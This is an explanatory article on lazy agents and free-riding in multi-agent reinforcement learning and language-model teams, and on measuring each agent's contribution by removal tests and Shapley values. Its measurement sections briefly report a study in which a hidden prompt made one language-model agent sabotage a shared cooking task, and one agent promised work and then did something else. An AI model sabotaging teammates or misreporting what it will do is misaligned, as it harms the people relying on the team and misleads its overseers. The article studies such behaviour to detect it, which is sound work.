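# Lazy agents and free-riding in AI teams trained on a shared reward

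## What a lazy agent is and where the idea came from

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn by trial and error to act together. Often they all learn from a single number, the team reward, which scores the whole team's result. A lazy agent is a team member whose trained behaviour adds little or nothing to that result, although it could add more by behaving differently. The name comes from Sunehag, Lever and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, who used it in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) for pairs of agents in which only one was active.

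They explain the fault with the example of a two-player football team, which they credit to Matthew Hausknecht's thesis *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The team's reward is the number of goals it scores. Once one player has become the better scorer, the other's shots produce much worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting.

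A made-up example shows why this counts as a fault. Suppose the stronger player scores from 50% of its attacks and the weaker player from 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of its partner, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average, so for now it is right to leave the ball to its partner. But suppose also that practice would make the weaker player as good as its partner, and that the team would then score from 70% of its attacks because a defence cannot cover two dangerous attackers at once. The team stays at 50% because the weaker player no longer takes the shots it would have learned from.

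Hausknecht's own experiments are less clear-cut than the example. He trained simulated attackers in Half Field Offense, an environment built on the software of the RoboCup football competition. With two attackers and no opponent, a single controller that ran both players learned to use only one. One player can solve that task alone, so the idle one may have been unnecessary rather than lazy, depending on whether its help could have made scoring faster or more reliable. The evidence of a fault is stronger in the experiment with one opponent. Hausknecht hypothesized that cross kicks between the two attackers would make scoring more reliable, but the agents learned neither crosses nor passes and relied on individual attacks.

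### How an agent learns from a team reward

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, for choosing the next action from what it has observed. Training changes the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually counting later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The value of a given point is the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Many methods learn values and derive the policy from them. For each available action, the network estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action now and acts well afterwards, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

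An agent improves its estimate for an action only by trying it. Training therefore includes exploration, which means trying actions that don't currently look best to learn what they lead to. A common method is to pick a random action on a small share of steps. Exploration lowers reward in the short run, and it fails when the agent is too unlikely to succeed by chance. In Hausknecht's environment, even a lone attacker never learned to approach the ball when only goals were rewarded, so he also rewarded it for getting closer to the ball, kicking it and moving it towards the goal.

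Agents also tend to see only part of their surroundings. In the mazes that Sunehag and colleagues built, each agent saw two squares to either side and four squares ahead. An agent can tell little about where it is from a single view that small, so its policy has to use its past observations and actions.

With several agents the set-up changes in one respect that matters a great deal. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines the cooperative problem as one in which every agent chooses from its own observations while a single joint reward depends on what all of them did. The simplest approach lets each agent learn as if it were alone. After each step, agent $i$ corrects its estimate $Q_i$ for the action that it has just taken:

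$$Q_i^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r + \gamma M_i)$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, and $M_i$ is the highest of the agent's estimates for the actions now open to it. The constant $\gamma$ discounts later reward, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the sum in the last bracket. Apart from $r$ and the two constants, everything in the rule is specific to agent $i$. The reward $r$ has no index because every agent receives the same reward, whatever it did.

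Suppose an agent stands still while a teammate scores somewhere outside its view. The reward is positive, so the rule raises the estimate for standing still. Similarly, the estimate for a useful action falls when the action coincides with a teammate's blunder. Sunehag and colleagues call these misleading signals spurious rewards. The errors would average out over enough trials if the teammates kept to fixed policies, but the teammates are also learning, so the average shifts. In Amato's account, each agent treats the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they learn.

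A single controller for the whole team avoids this problem by treating the team as one agent that chooses a joint action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With eight possible actions per agent, as in the DeepMind mazes, two agents have 64 joint actions and five have 32,768. Central control also does not prevent laziness. The DeepMind group described one active agent and one lazy one under a controller of this kind.

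Their explanation of the fault is not quite consistent. The abstract attributes it to partial observation. In the introduction, the cause is that once one agent has learned something useful, the second agent's exploration hinders the first and lowers the team reward, which discourages the second from learning. The football example supports the introduction, because a weak shooter who could see the whole pitch would still learn to avoid shooting. The three-page conference version, *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Based On Team Reward* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2018), keeps both explanations but omits the football example.

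Discussions of lazy agents often raise credit assignment, the task of working out how much each agent's actions contributed to the team reward, so that each can learn from it. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, traces the problem back to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and suggests that a win or loss alone may not carry enough information to solve it. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) links this problem to laziness, since agents that cannot determine their own contribution may become complacent over time.

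The other idea is parameter sharing, in which several agents use the same network weights, so each learns from the others' experience. In Hausknecht's pairs, sharing some of the layers encouraged both players to take part even when one could have managed alone. Agents with the same weights tend to behave alike, so a designer who wants them to differ adds a role identifier, an input that indicates which agent the network is acting for.

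### Four cases that look alike

Researchers have since used "lazy" to mean several things. In *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) use it for a symptom, in which some agents leave all the work to their teammates. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses "laziness" for a property of the reward, namely that a badly behaving agent still collects positive reward when the others behave well. Every team with a shared reward has that property, even when all its agents work, so it can be at most a cause of agents not contributing. An agent that seems to do nothing in a trained team could be in any of four situations.

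A lazy agent may never have learned to help. The weaker footballer is one example, and another is an agent whose useful actions had effects that were hard to detect because of noise from its teammates' rewards. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) suggest that lazy agents may arise when agents fail to understand whether they caused the reward. Such an agent gains nothing from being passive, since a better policy exists for both the agent and the team, but training did not find it.

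The agent may instead be avoiding a penalty that falls only on whichever agent makes the effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) lists checking a claim, inspecting a plan and flagging a risk as actions that use tokens, time and computation but often benefit another agent or the system as a whole. If a language-model agent's own reward includes a penalty for those tokens, it can get a higher reward by keeping quiet.

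Sometimes the team needs an agent to be idle. A reserve that steps in only when a teammate fails will look useless in every run where nothing fails. Specialists are harder to judge, as Checkers, one of the DeepMind tasks, shows. Two players move around a map of apples and lemons, with a wall of lemons between them and the apples. The team gains 10 points when the first player eats an apple and loses 10 when it eats a lemon. For the second player, the gain and loss are 1 point each. The second player should therefore leave every apple to its teammate, which earns the team 9 more points per apple, and eat the lemons in the way, which reduces the team's loss by 9 points for each lemon the first player would otherwise have had to eat. A second player that does this perfectly scores only negative points itself, so anyone who ranked the two by their individual points would single it out for retraining.

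The last case is an agent that moves, sends messages or calls tools without affecting the result. An activity count would not identify this agent as lazy. *Lazy Agents* (Liu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) improves on activity counts because it defines fully lazy agents by the causal effect of their actions on external states, meaning the state of things outside the agents themselves. This definition covers an agent that runs in circles, but it misses one that changes a great deal to no purpose, because influence, the extent to which an action changes what happens next, may be useful, useless or harmful.

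Of these, only the specialist or reserve is not a lazy agent, because it could not add more to the result by changing its own policy. The other three have the same symptom but little else in common.

### Free-riding and social loafing

Only some lazy agents are free-riders in the economic sense, which means enjoying the result of a joint effort while holding back effort that would cost them something. When all agents receive the same team reward and effort has no private cost, an agent gains nothing by being idle, because withholding useful effort lowers its own reward by as much as everyone else's. In the theory of moral hazard in teams, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* takes from the economist Bengt Holmström, an agent is likewise tempted to free-ride only when its share of the benefit is smaller than its own cost.

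The weaker footballer is not a free-rider by this standard. It avoids shooting because its shots lower the team reward, and learning to shoot would serve it equally well.

The effect of a penalty for effort depends on which agents bear it. If the designer subtracts a small amount from the team reward for every step that any agent takes, all agents bear the penalty equally, and an agent that then moves less is reducing the team's penalty, as the designer intended. Agents have an incentive to leave work to others when the penalty applies only to the agent that moved. The two-player analysis in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a reward of this form, a shared reward minus a personal term.

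Psychologists call it social loafing when people try less hard in a group than they would alone, and papers on language models now borrow the idea. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites Ringelmann (1913) and Latané and colleagues (1979) for the claim that individual effort declines as group pressure rises. It describes models that skip their own derivation and go along with a simulated crowd of peers, a pattern it likens to "cognitive loafing". *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026), on teams of language models with misaligned members, also cites studies of social loafing and free-rider effects. The DeepMind group, by contrast, used the everyday word "lazy" and cited no work on loafing.

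A lazy agent can look like a person who is loafing, but the comparison doesn't extend to motive. A person who works less hard is less tired afterwards. A trained agent gains nothing from doing less unless its designer or training objective penalizes effort, because standing still and running are two outputs of the same network. Tokens cost the operator money, but they don't affect the agent's reward unless someone subtracts them from it. A manager's remedies for human loafing, such as closer supervision or a bonus for effort, may therefore fail to address the problem when an agent never learned how to be useful.

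Checkers shows that fixing a problem before diagnosing it can do harm. Suppose an engineer notices the second player's poor record and decides to reward each player for its own points. The second player now loses a point for every lemon it clears and gains one for every apple it takes from its teammate, so the new reward discourages the behaviour that made it valuable.

The sensible order is to measure each agent's contribution separately, then find the cause of any laziness, then choose a remedy. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of language-model teams evaluated the team as a whole, which makes it difficult to attribute a failure to any single model. The engineer has to measure again after applying the remedy, because a reward for activity or influence can make an idle agent busy without making it useful.

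## How to tell whether an agent is contributing

A team with an idle member can earn the same reward as a team in which everyone works. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained teams with several learning methods on a simulated task in which agents choose jobs scattered over a map, then compared the methods two at a time, 276 pairs in all. In 121 pairs, the average scores were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those, one team's agents lost at least twice as many turns to forced idling as the other's.

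These agents were not lazy, because the environment doesn't let an agent choose to idle while jobs remain. An agent has to idle for a turn when a closer teammate has picked the same job. The result still matters to an auditor because it shows that a large difference in lost work may barely change the score. To find a lazy agent, an auditor has to measure each agent separately, and the available tests range from reading the logs to running every possible sub-team.

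### Counting idle actions

The easiest test is to count how often each agent does nothing and how often it does something useful. Cardei and colleagues recorded the share of steps on which simulated warehouse robots did nothing and how unevenly the robots split the deliveries. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for competing teams, can log 11,192 values per game, and 81% of them record who did what to whom, such as which healer healed which ally. For language models, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) treats an agent as lazy if its output is empty or merely copies the other agent's response. Where effort has a private cost, one can also measure the gap between the agents' effort costs.

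Activity counts can undervalue a good reserve agent, which is often idle, and overvalue a busy agent that does harm. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, four language-model agents made soup in a simulated kitchen while a hidden prompt caused one of them to misbehave. The most damaging of the three prompts made the agent carry half-finished items to out-of-the-way tables. A count of moves and items handled would not have singled that agent out.

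A low rate of collisions or other problems can also be misleading. On one warehouse map, the robots that Cardei and colleagues trained with a method called MAPPO almost never got in each other's way. Their rate of cancelled moves was 0.0016, compared with 0.0227 for robots trained with a related method, IPPO. But the MAPPO robots made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for the IPPO robots, so they may have avoided collisions by hardly taking part.

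Measures of influence have the same weakness. One can hide a language model's text from its partner and record how much the partner's reply changes, but a harmful message changes the reply too. Liu and colleagues base their causal definition of a fully lazy agent on influence, but acknowledge that laziness may take other forms. A high idle count or a low influence score is a good reason to look more closely at an agent, but one has to change what the agent does and see what happens to the result to find out whether it contributes.

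### Removing an agent

The removal test compares the trained team's result with its result when one agent does nothing. If $N$ is the whole team and $v(S)$ is the average result when only the agents in the group $S$ act, the removal score of agent $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

A team of $n$ agents needs $n+1$ evaluations, one with the full team and one with each agent absent in turn. Each evaluation has to cover many episodes, because the result of a single episode may depend on luck.

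A comparison should change only the part being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating software agents, warns against comparing versions that also differ in their prompt, context budget or number of retries. It adds that components interact. If a retrieval tool helps only when a summarizer shortens its output, removing the tool from the full system shows only how much it helps when the summarizer is present.

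The effect of removing an agent also depends on who takes over its work. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team of language models that answers questions from public data. The researchers removed one specialist at a time and let the coordinating agent fill the gap. Across five underlying models, the team without its analysis agent lost between 76% and 100% of comparisons with the full team, and the team without its data-discovery agent lost between 79.5% and 98%. These figures measure what each specialist added over a generalist doing the same job, rather than the effect of leaving the job undone.

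Removal scores can be negative, meaning that the team does better without the agent. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) reports the effect of removing individual agents from a team of language-model agents that made trading decisions, measured by the Sharpe ratio, a risk-adjusted return. In one version of the system, the full team's ratio ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across five settings. Removing the quantitative, qualitative, news or macroeconomic agent raised the ratio in every setting, by 0.12 to 0.50, though the smallest gains may be noise. Removing the technical-analysis agent lowered it by 0.40 to 0.66 in four of the five. The team seems to have done better without any one of the first four agents, but the scores don't show what would happen if all four were removed, because each was measured with the other three still present.

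Removing agents together as well as one at a time helps show whether they are substitutes. If they are, removing either one would lower the team's score only a little, while removing both would lower it a lot. *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) ran this test on 400 cases for two agents in a medical team. The team's score fell in all six specialties when either agent was removed. The paper concludes from the score with both removed that their contributions are additive.

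Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, apply the removal test at every step of an episode and call the result agent importance. At each step, their program makes one copy of the environment per agent. In the original environment all agents take their chosen actions and the team earns $r^t$. In agent $i$'s copy, agent $i$ does nothing while the others act as before, and the team earns $r^t_{-i}$. Agent importance is the average difference over the $T$ steps of the evaluation:

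$$\text{importance}_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^t - r^t_{-i}\right)$$

Mahjoub and colleagues tested agent importance on a foraging task and a warehouse task, each with four agents. Both environments also compute individual rewards, which the agents never saw in training. Agent importance correlated strongly with these rewards and with the Shapley value, which takes more computation but may rank the agents a little more consistently. In another test, they fixed the skill levels of three foragers at 1, 2 and 3, and the agent importance scores were in the right order and roughly the right sizes.

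Agent importance suits both tasks because the reward comes as soon as an agent picks up food or delivers a shelf. It compares rewards only within the current step, so it misses help that raises the reward only later. In Checkers, the second player clears lemons out of its teammate's way. The team loses 1 point when the player takes a lemon and nothing when the player does nothing, so the step counts against the player. By the time the teammate walks through the gap, the lemon is missing from every copy, and the player gets no credit for clearing it. Even a perfect second player would end up with negative importance. The removal test over whole episodes would credit the player, because it also counts the points that the teammate saves later.

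Many simulators are also hard to copy mid-episode, and the copies take up memory. An agent that does nothing stays on the map, where it can block a corridor or distract its teammates, so the test isn't quite the same as removing the agent.

Whether unequal scores point to a fault depends on the task. The foraging environment redraws every agent's skill level at the start of each episode, so over many episodes the agents should contribute about equally, and Mahjoub and colleagues treat a wide spread in scores there as a warning. In a battle scenario modelled on the game StarCraft II, the best known strategy sacrifices some of the marines early, so those marines should score low.

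Repeating a measurement during training can show when a problem starts. Mahjoub and colleagues evaluated their teams at 201 points in each run. In *Avoiding collaborative paradox in multi‐agent reinforcement learning*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe teams whose total return drops partway through training. They attribute the drop to social loafing and use a loafing metric to track it and stop training early. Stopping early preserves the team from before the drop but doesn't teach the passive agent anything. An engineer who detects loafing this way still needs a removal test to find which agent has stopped contributing.

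### Choosing what takes the agent's place

When estimating an agent's contribution, its actions can be replaced with doing nothing, random actions or the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) compared these three substitutes in *Collective eXplainable AI*. One test used Harvest, an environment where agents pick apples from trees that stop producing once they are bare. On average, the contribution estimates based on a teammate's actions differed by 73.1 reward units from those based on doing nothing, but by only 20.5 from those based on random actions. The whole team earned only about 450, so the choice of substitute matters a good deal. Heuillet and colleagues prefer doing nothing, because agents that move at random strip trees bare, which lowers the team's reward.

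A random substitute can even make a lazy agent look useful. If an agent in Harvest stands still for the whole game, its removal score is zero when the substitute also stands still. But if the substitute moves at random and ruins some trees, the idle agent gets a positive score merely for causing less damage. Some simulators have no do-nothing action, so random actions may be the only easy choice. In that case, it helps to also run an idle policy built from harmless moves, where possible.

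Replacing the agent's policy with another trained one, such as that of an active agent from a different training run, tests whether the agent could have done more. If the team's result improves, the original policy was leaving useful work undone, which is what makes an agent lazy. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the replacement may be capable but have learned different habits, such as waiting for a pass on the other side of the field.

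### The Shapley value

A removal score describes an agent's worth to the full team only. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture, also takes smaller teams into account:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order. $S$ is the group already present when agent $i$ arrives, and $|S|$ is its size. The last bracket is what agent $i$ adds to that group, and the fraction is the probability that exactly this group arrives before it. With two agents, as *Shapley-Coop* (2025) points out, the sum is just the average of what the agent achieves alone and what it adds to its partner:

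$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(v(1,2)-v(2)\bigr)$$

This assumes that a team in which nobody acts scores zero. The agents' Shapley values then add up to the full team's result, and an agent that adds nothing to any group has a value of zero.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. A team of $n$ agents has $2^n$ possible groups, so the exact calculation needs 128 evaluations for seven agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. The removal test needs 8 for seven agents and 21 for twenty. Mahjoub and colleagues timed the exact calculation with 20 agents and found that it took about two hours for a single step of the environment.

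Heuillet and colleagues reduce the computation by sampling. For each agent, they draw $M$ random groups and run one episode of each group with the agent and one without it. With five agents in Harvest, this took about an hour for $M = 100$ and ten hours for $M = 1{,}000$ on a six-core desktop processor. They checked the estimates against exact values in a game where three predators chase a prey. When the predators were equally fast, the estimates were off by 5% on average. When the speeds differed, the error was 8% for the two faster predators and 53% for the slowest, whose true value was close to zero. The 53% error is small in absolute terms, but low contributors are the agents an auditor cares about, so it's better to report their scores in reward units with an error range.

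The structure of a workflow can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. In *HiveMind* (2025), seven language-model agents pass work along fixed routes, and many of the 128 possible groups of agents lack a stage that the rest of the group depends on. *HiveMind* gives those groups a score of zero without running them, which leaves 49 to evaluate and keeps the values exact.

*An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) avoids the calculation in some settings by having a language-model judge score each agent's contribution from the dialogue, the agents' outputs and the final answer. This takes far less computation, but it doesn't show what the team would have done without the agent. One of the misbehaving agents in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* promised to handle a task and then did something else. A judge that relied on the conversation might well give that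 agent credit.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a measure called SLIC that uses only the workflow that took place. Its first experiment compares SLIC with Shapley values on a medical task in which three agents solve separate parts without interacting. That is a reasonable consistency check, but it leaves out the hard cases, where agents duplicate or depend on each other's work.

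Any method that measures an agent's contribution by removing it has to remove it from every role it plays. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) studies a system in which language models of different sizes propose plans for a task, a jury of models scores the plans, and the winner does the task. When the system had no shared memory, the largest model had the highest Shapley value in every condition, even where the system selected other models more often. Part of that value came from its work on the jury, so counting the tasks it won, or removing it only from the proposal stage, would have underestimated its contribution.

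Shapley values and removal scores are averages, so they can't explain a single episode or action, as Heuillet and colleagues stress. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for individual decisions where the agents' predictions about the future disagree. Such a test may help find when teamwork broke down, but it doesn't measure how much an agent contributes.

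### Three teams that always succeed

The three teams below show why one measure is not enough. Each has two agents and succeeds every time. Here $v$ is the success rate when absent agents do nothing.

| Team | $v(1)$ | $v(2)$ | $v(1,2)$ | Removal scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either agent can do the job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Idle partner: only agent 1 does the job | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
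| Interdependent: the job needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Agent 2 has a removal score of zero both in the redundant team, where it could fully replace agent 1, and in the team with an idle partner, where it does nothing useful. The Shapley value distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't distinguish the redundant team from the interdependent one, since it is ½ for every agent in both. An auditor of two agents can avoid the problem by reporting the team's success rate with both agents, with each alone, and with neither. The removal test has already measured all but the last, so this takes no extra runs if the team scores zero when nobody acts.

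Redundancy is a practical concern for teams of language models. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates the correlation between agents' contributions at 0.56 to 0.85 in language-model debates, compared with 0.02 to 0.35 in three published studies of human groups. In a debate between agents this similar, each could do its full share and still have a removal score near zero. The paper compares only the loss of efficiency and does not claim that the models loaf.

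When agent 2's removal score is zero, the next step is to test it without its teammate. If agent 2 does the job alone, as in the redundant team, it can serve as a backup. If it fails, it may never have learned anything useful, or it may be good at a supporting role that is useless without a partner. It may also fail because its motionless teammate is blocking the doorway.

A harder task can help to separate these possibilities. At a success rate of 100%, nothing agent 2 learns can raise the score. The engineer can make the task harder, for instance by adding deliveries or shortening the time limit, until agent 1 can no longer cope alone. Suppose agent 1 alone now succeeds in 60% of episodes. If the pair succeeds in 80%, agent 2 helps when the team needs it. If the pair also succeeds in 60%, agent 2 is still adding nothing. The new task should resemble the training task, because an agent may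 fail on an unfamiliar one for reasons unrelated to laziness.

The last step is to freeze the teammates' policies and retrain agent 2, which then faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. If the team's success rate rises from 60% to 80%, a better policy existed and agent 2 was lazy. If it doesn't rise, agent 2 may be unnecessary, but the retraining may also have failed for the same reason as the original training. That second explanation becomes less likely if several attempts with more exploration also fail. Freezing the teammates can also prevent an agent's improvement from raising the success rate. For example, a footballer who has learned never to pass will keep ignoring a partner who has become a good shooter. Both players then need further training before the partner's improvement can affect the result.

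Harvest is a real example of an unresolved case. Heuillet and colleagues suspected from the start that six agents were too many for the map. Five of the six had nearly equal Shapley values, while Agent 5's was close to zero. It wandered about, picked no apples and sometimes ran into the edge of the map. When they removed it, the team still earned about 450. This is good evidence that Agent 5 added nothing, but it could have been either lazy or surplus, since the other five may already have picked as many apples as the trees could sustain. Retraining Agent 5 beside its frozen teammates would help show which it was.

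*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) reports nearly the reverse of this retraining test. A language model plays three roles, and the researchers switched off training for one role at a time while the others kept learning. Performance fell by 2.08% when the solver wasn't trained, 1.97% when the question proposer wasn't and 2.63% when the judge wasn't. The drops suggest that training each role helped, but they don't show whether any role could have learned more.

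### Checking a repair

After an engineer changes the reward or the training method, the same measurements can show whether the change worked. The engineer needs to train both versions of the team from scratch, with the same amount of training and several random seeds, because an agent may become active or passive by chance in any one run. Mahjoub and colleagues used ten independent runs for their main results, and Cardei and colleagues used five.

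Averaging each agent's score over several runs can also hide idle agents. Suppose agent 1 does all the work in five runs out of ten and agent 2 does all of it in the other five. Each agent's average Shapley value is then ½, the same as if they had shared the work equally in every run. Averaging the lowest score from each run avoids this problem, because the result is 0 for the teams with an idle member and ½ for the teams that share the work. If the agents have different roles, the engineer should also compare scores by role, since the lowest score may belong to a role that the task rarely needs.

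Both versions should then be scored on the original team reward, without any bonus or penalty the repair added. Cardei and colleagues did this after adding a training penalty for agents that lost out when several chose the same job. The rate of these clashes fell by 22.4% for one learning method and 3.8% for another, but the original task score changed by less than 0.4% for every method they tried. If they had included the penalty in the final score, the drop in clashes could have looked like better performance.

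The per-agent scores before and after a repair belong next to the team's result, because an agent's removal score can rise without the team improving. If a repair turned the idle-partner team in the table into the interdependent one, agent 2's removal score would rise from 0 to 1, but the team would succeed no more often than before, and agent 1 could no longer do the job alone. A real improvement would raise the team's result, at least under heavier load, or give the team a backup it didn't have. Each agent's success rate when working alone reveals the difference.

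The comparison also needs a single-agent baseline, meaning one agent trained alone on the same task. This differs from $v(1)$, which comes from an agent that learned alongside a partner and may rely on it. If the lone agent does as well as the repaired team even under heavy load, the task probably doesn't need a team, and there is little point in making the second agent busier. With language models, the lone agent should be allowed as many model calls as the whole team. Otherwise, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, the comparison changes the number of attempts as well as the team's structure, and the team may win only because it had more tries.

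## How the learning process makes an agent passive

When a lazy agent improves after being retrained beside frozen teammates, the original training missed a better policy. This can happen without a conflict of interest. Even if effort carries no penalty and every agent receives the same reward, an agent may become passive because its practice hurts the team, rewards earned by its teammates obscure its own effect, it can't tell where a reward came from, or rewards are too rare to learn from.

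These problems have persisted since the small mazes of 2017. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in both classical teams and teams of language models. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding and lazy agents together as one of five recurring failures. It describes an agent that contributes negligibly but gets equal credit, without specifying the cause. Language models that take turns can also stop contributing because of a bias from averaging over turns, but the causes discussed here can affect any team that learns by trial and error.

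### Practice that costs the team

In the football example, with success rates of 50% and 10%, the team scores 0.4 fewer goals on average each time the weaker player shoots instead of its partner. Suppose the weaker player picks at random between shooting and leaving the ball to its partner in 5% of attacks, and otherwise takes the option with the higher estimate. It then shoots in 25 of every 1,000 attacks, and the team scores 10 fewer goals as a result. If it needs 2,000 shots to catch up with its partner, training has to last 80,000 attacks. Engineers often lower the random share as training goes on, so the weaker player may stop getting practice long before that.

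The practice would be worthwhile. If the weaker player scores from 30% of its shots on average while it learns, the team scores 400 fewer goals over the 2,000 shots than it would if that player left the ball. Two good scorers who succeed in 70% of attacks make up that loss within 2,000 attacks, and a pair that reached only 60% would need 4,000. But the learning rule's term for later reward, $\gamma M_i$, covers only what the agent can expect to receive given its present estimates, and leaves out what it could receive after becoming a better shooter. The estimates of 0.1 for shooting and 0.5 for leaving the ball are both correct for the players as they are. The weaker player won't choose to shoot until its own success rate passes 50%, and extra data at its present skill only makes the two estimates more accurate.

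An agent can also get in the way without taking anything from its partner. In a narrow corridor, a beginner that moves at random blocks a partner that already knows the route, so almost any exploration by the beginner lowers the team reward.

Two equally skilled agents can discourage each other as well. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (2023) analyses tasks that succeed only if every agent cooperates. An agent that learns one value per action, without regard to what its teammates are doing at the time, ends up with an average:

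$$Q_i(a) = \sum_k p_k\, Q(a, u_k)$$

Here $u_k$ is one combination of the teammates' actions, $p_k$ is how often it occurs, and $Q(a,u_k)$ is the value of agent $i$'s action $a$ when the teammates choose that combination.

Suppose two agents can carry a crate together. The team gains 8 points if both lift, loses 12 if only one lifts and drops it, and scores zero if neither lifts. Each agent has eight possible actions, one of which is lifting. A partner that acts at random lifts one time in eight, so lifting is worth $8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} - 12 \times \tfrac{7}{8} = -9.5$ and any other action is worth $-12 \times \tfrac{1}{8} = -1.5$. Both agents therefore learn to leave the crate alone. Lifting becomes the better choice only if the partner lifts more than three times in eight, but the partner is also learning to lift less often. Independent learners can fail in this way even in small games.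 Sunehag and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Claus and Boutilier, in which such learners failed a game with two agents, three actions each and no changing state.

An agent that has become passive for any of these reasons estimates a clearly higher value for inactivity than for acting. These estimates are right in the short run, because the team reward drops whenever the engineer makes the agent act.

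### Teammates' rewards as noise

An agent may be useful from the start and still fail to detect it. Suppose the team reward is the sum of $n$ independent parts, one per agent, each with a variance of 1, and that one agent's better action adds 1 to the average. The team reward has a variance of $n$. If the agent tries each of two actions $k$ times and compares the average rewards, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2n/k}$. For the true gap of 1 to equal two standard errors,

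$$1 = 2\sqrt{\frac{2n}{k}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 8n$$

The agent needs 16 trials per action in a team of two, 80 in a team of ten and 800 in a team of a hundred. If it received only its own part of the reward, it would need 8 trials, whatever the team's size. Dividing the team reward by the number of agents doesn't change these figures, because it shrinks the agent's effect and the noise by the same factor.

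With too few trials, many agents rank their actions wrongly. If each agent in a team of a hundred tries each action only 16 times, which is enough in a team of two, and the noise is roughly normal, about 39% of the agents will rate the worse action higher. Although the errors don't in themselves favour idleness, an agent that underrates working seldom tries it again and so gets little data to correct its estimate, whereas an agent that overrates working gets that data by continuing to work.

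Noise of this kind is a weak explanation for an idle agent in a team of two, since 16 trials are few in a training run of many thousands of episodes. It is a stronger explanation when one agent's rewards are much larger than the other's. In Checkers, the first player's apples and lemons count ten times as much as the second player's. If the first player's part of the reward also has ten times the standard deviation of the second's, the total variance is 101 rather than 2, and the second player needs 808 trials per action to detect an effect of 1 point.

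A cleverer algorithm can do better than $8n$, but not without limit. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a lower bound for every method that learns only from the team's total. In their worst case, each agent makes a single choice between a right and a wrong action, and the reward is the share of agents that chose correctly. That share can take only $n+1$ values, so $m$ trials can produce at most $(n+1)^m$ different records of rewards. An algorithm without randomness can end up with at most one policy per record, while there are $2^n$ possible combinations of right actions. With too few trials, it can't come close to most of them. To get within 0.05 of the best possible score of 1, the number of trials must satisfy

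$$m \ge \frac{0.32\,n - 1.39}{\ln(n+1)}$$

The bound is 7 trials for a hundred agents, 47 for a thousand and 348 for ten thousand. These are much smaller than $8n$ because the rewards in the proof have no noise and the bound allows for an ideal algorithm that uses the whole team's actions, while an independent learner uses only its own. Even so, the number of trials the ideal algorithm needs grows almost in proportion to the size of the team.

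Bagnell and Ng show that if the algorithm also receives each agent's own reward, the number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that each agent directly affects few others and that exploration covers every local situation. They also simulated a ring of computers in which a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Learning from local rewards was much faster than learning from the total reward, although it doesn't guarantee the best joint policy.

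Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, studied how agents' learning changes as a team grows. Each agent receives the average of all members' rewards. In the smallest environment, one of the four places gives a reward only after an agent has visited another place that gives none. A lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward because it never learned to make the unrewarded visit. Two agents earned 66.5%. A shared reward can therefore also prevent passivity, because an agent making the unrewarded visit gets a share whenever its teammate is collecting a reward.

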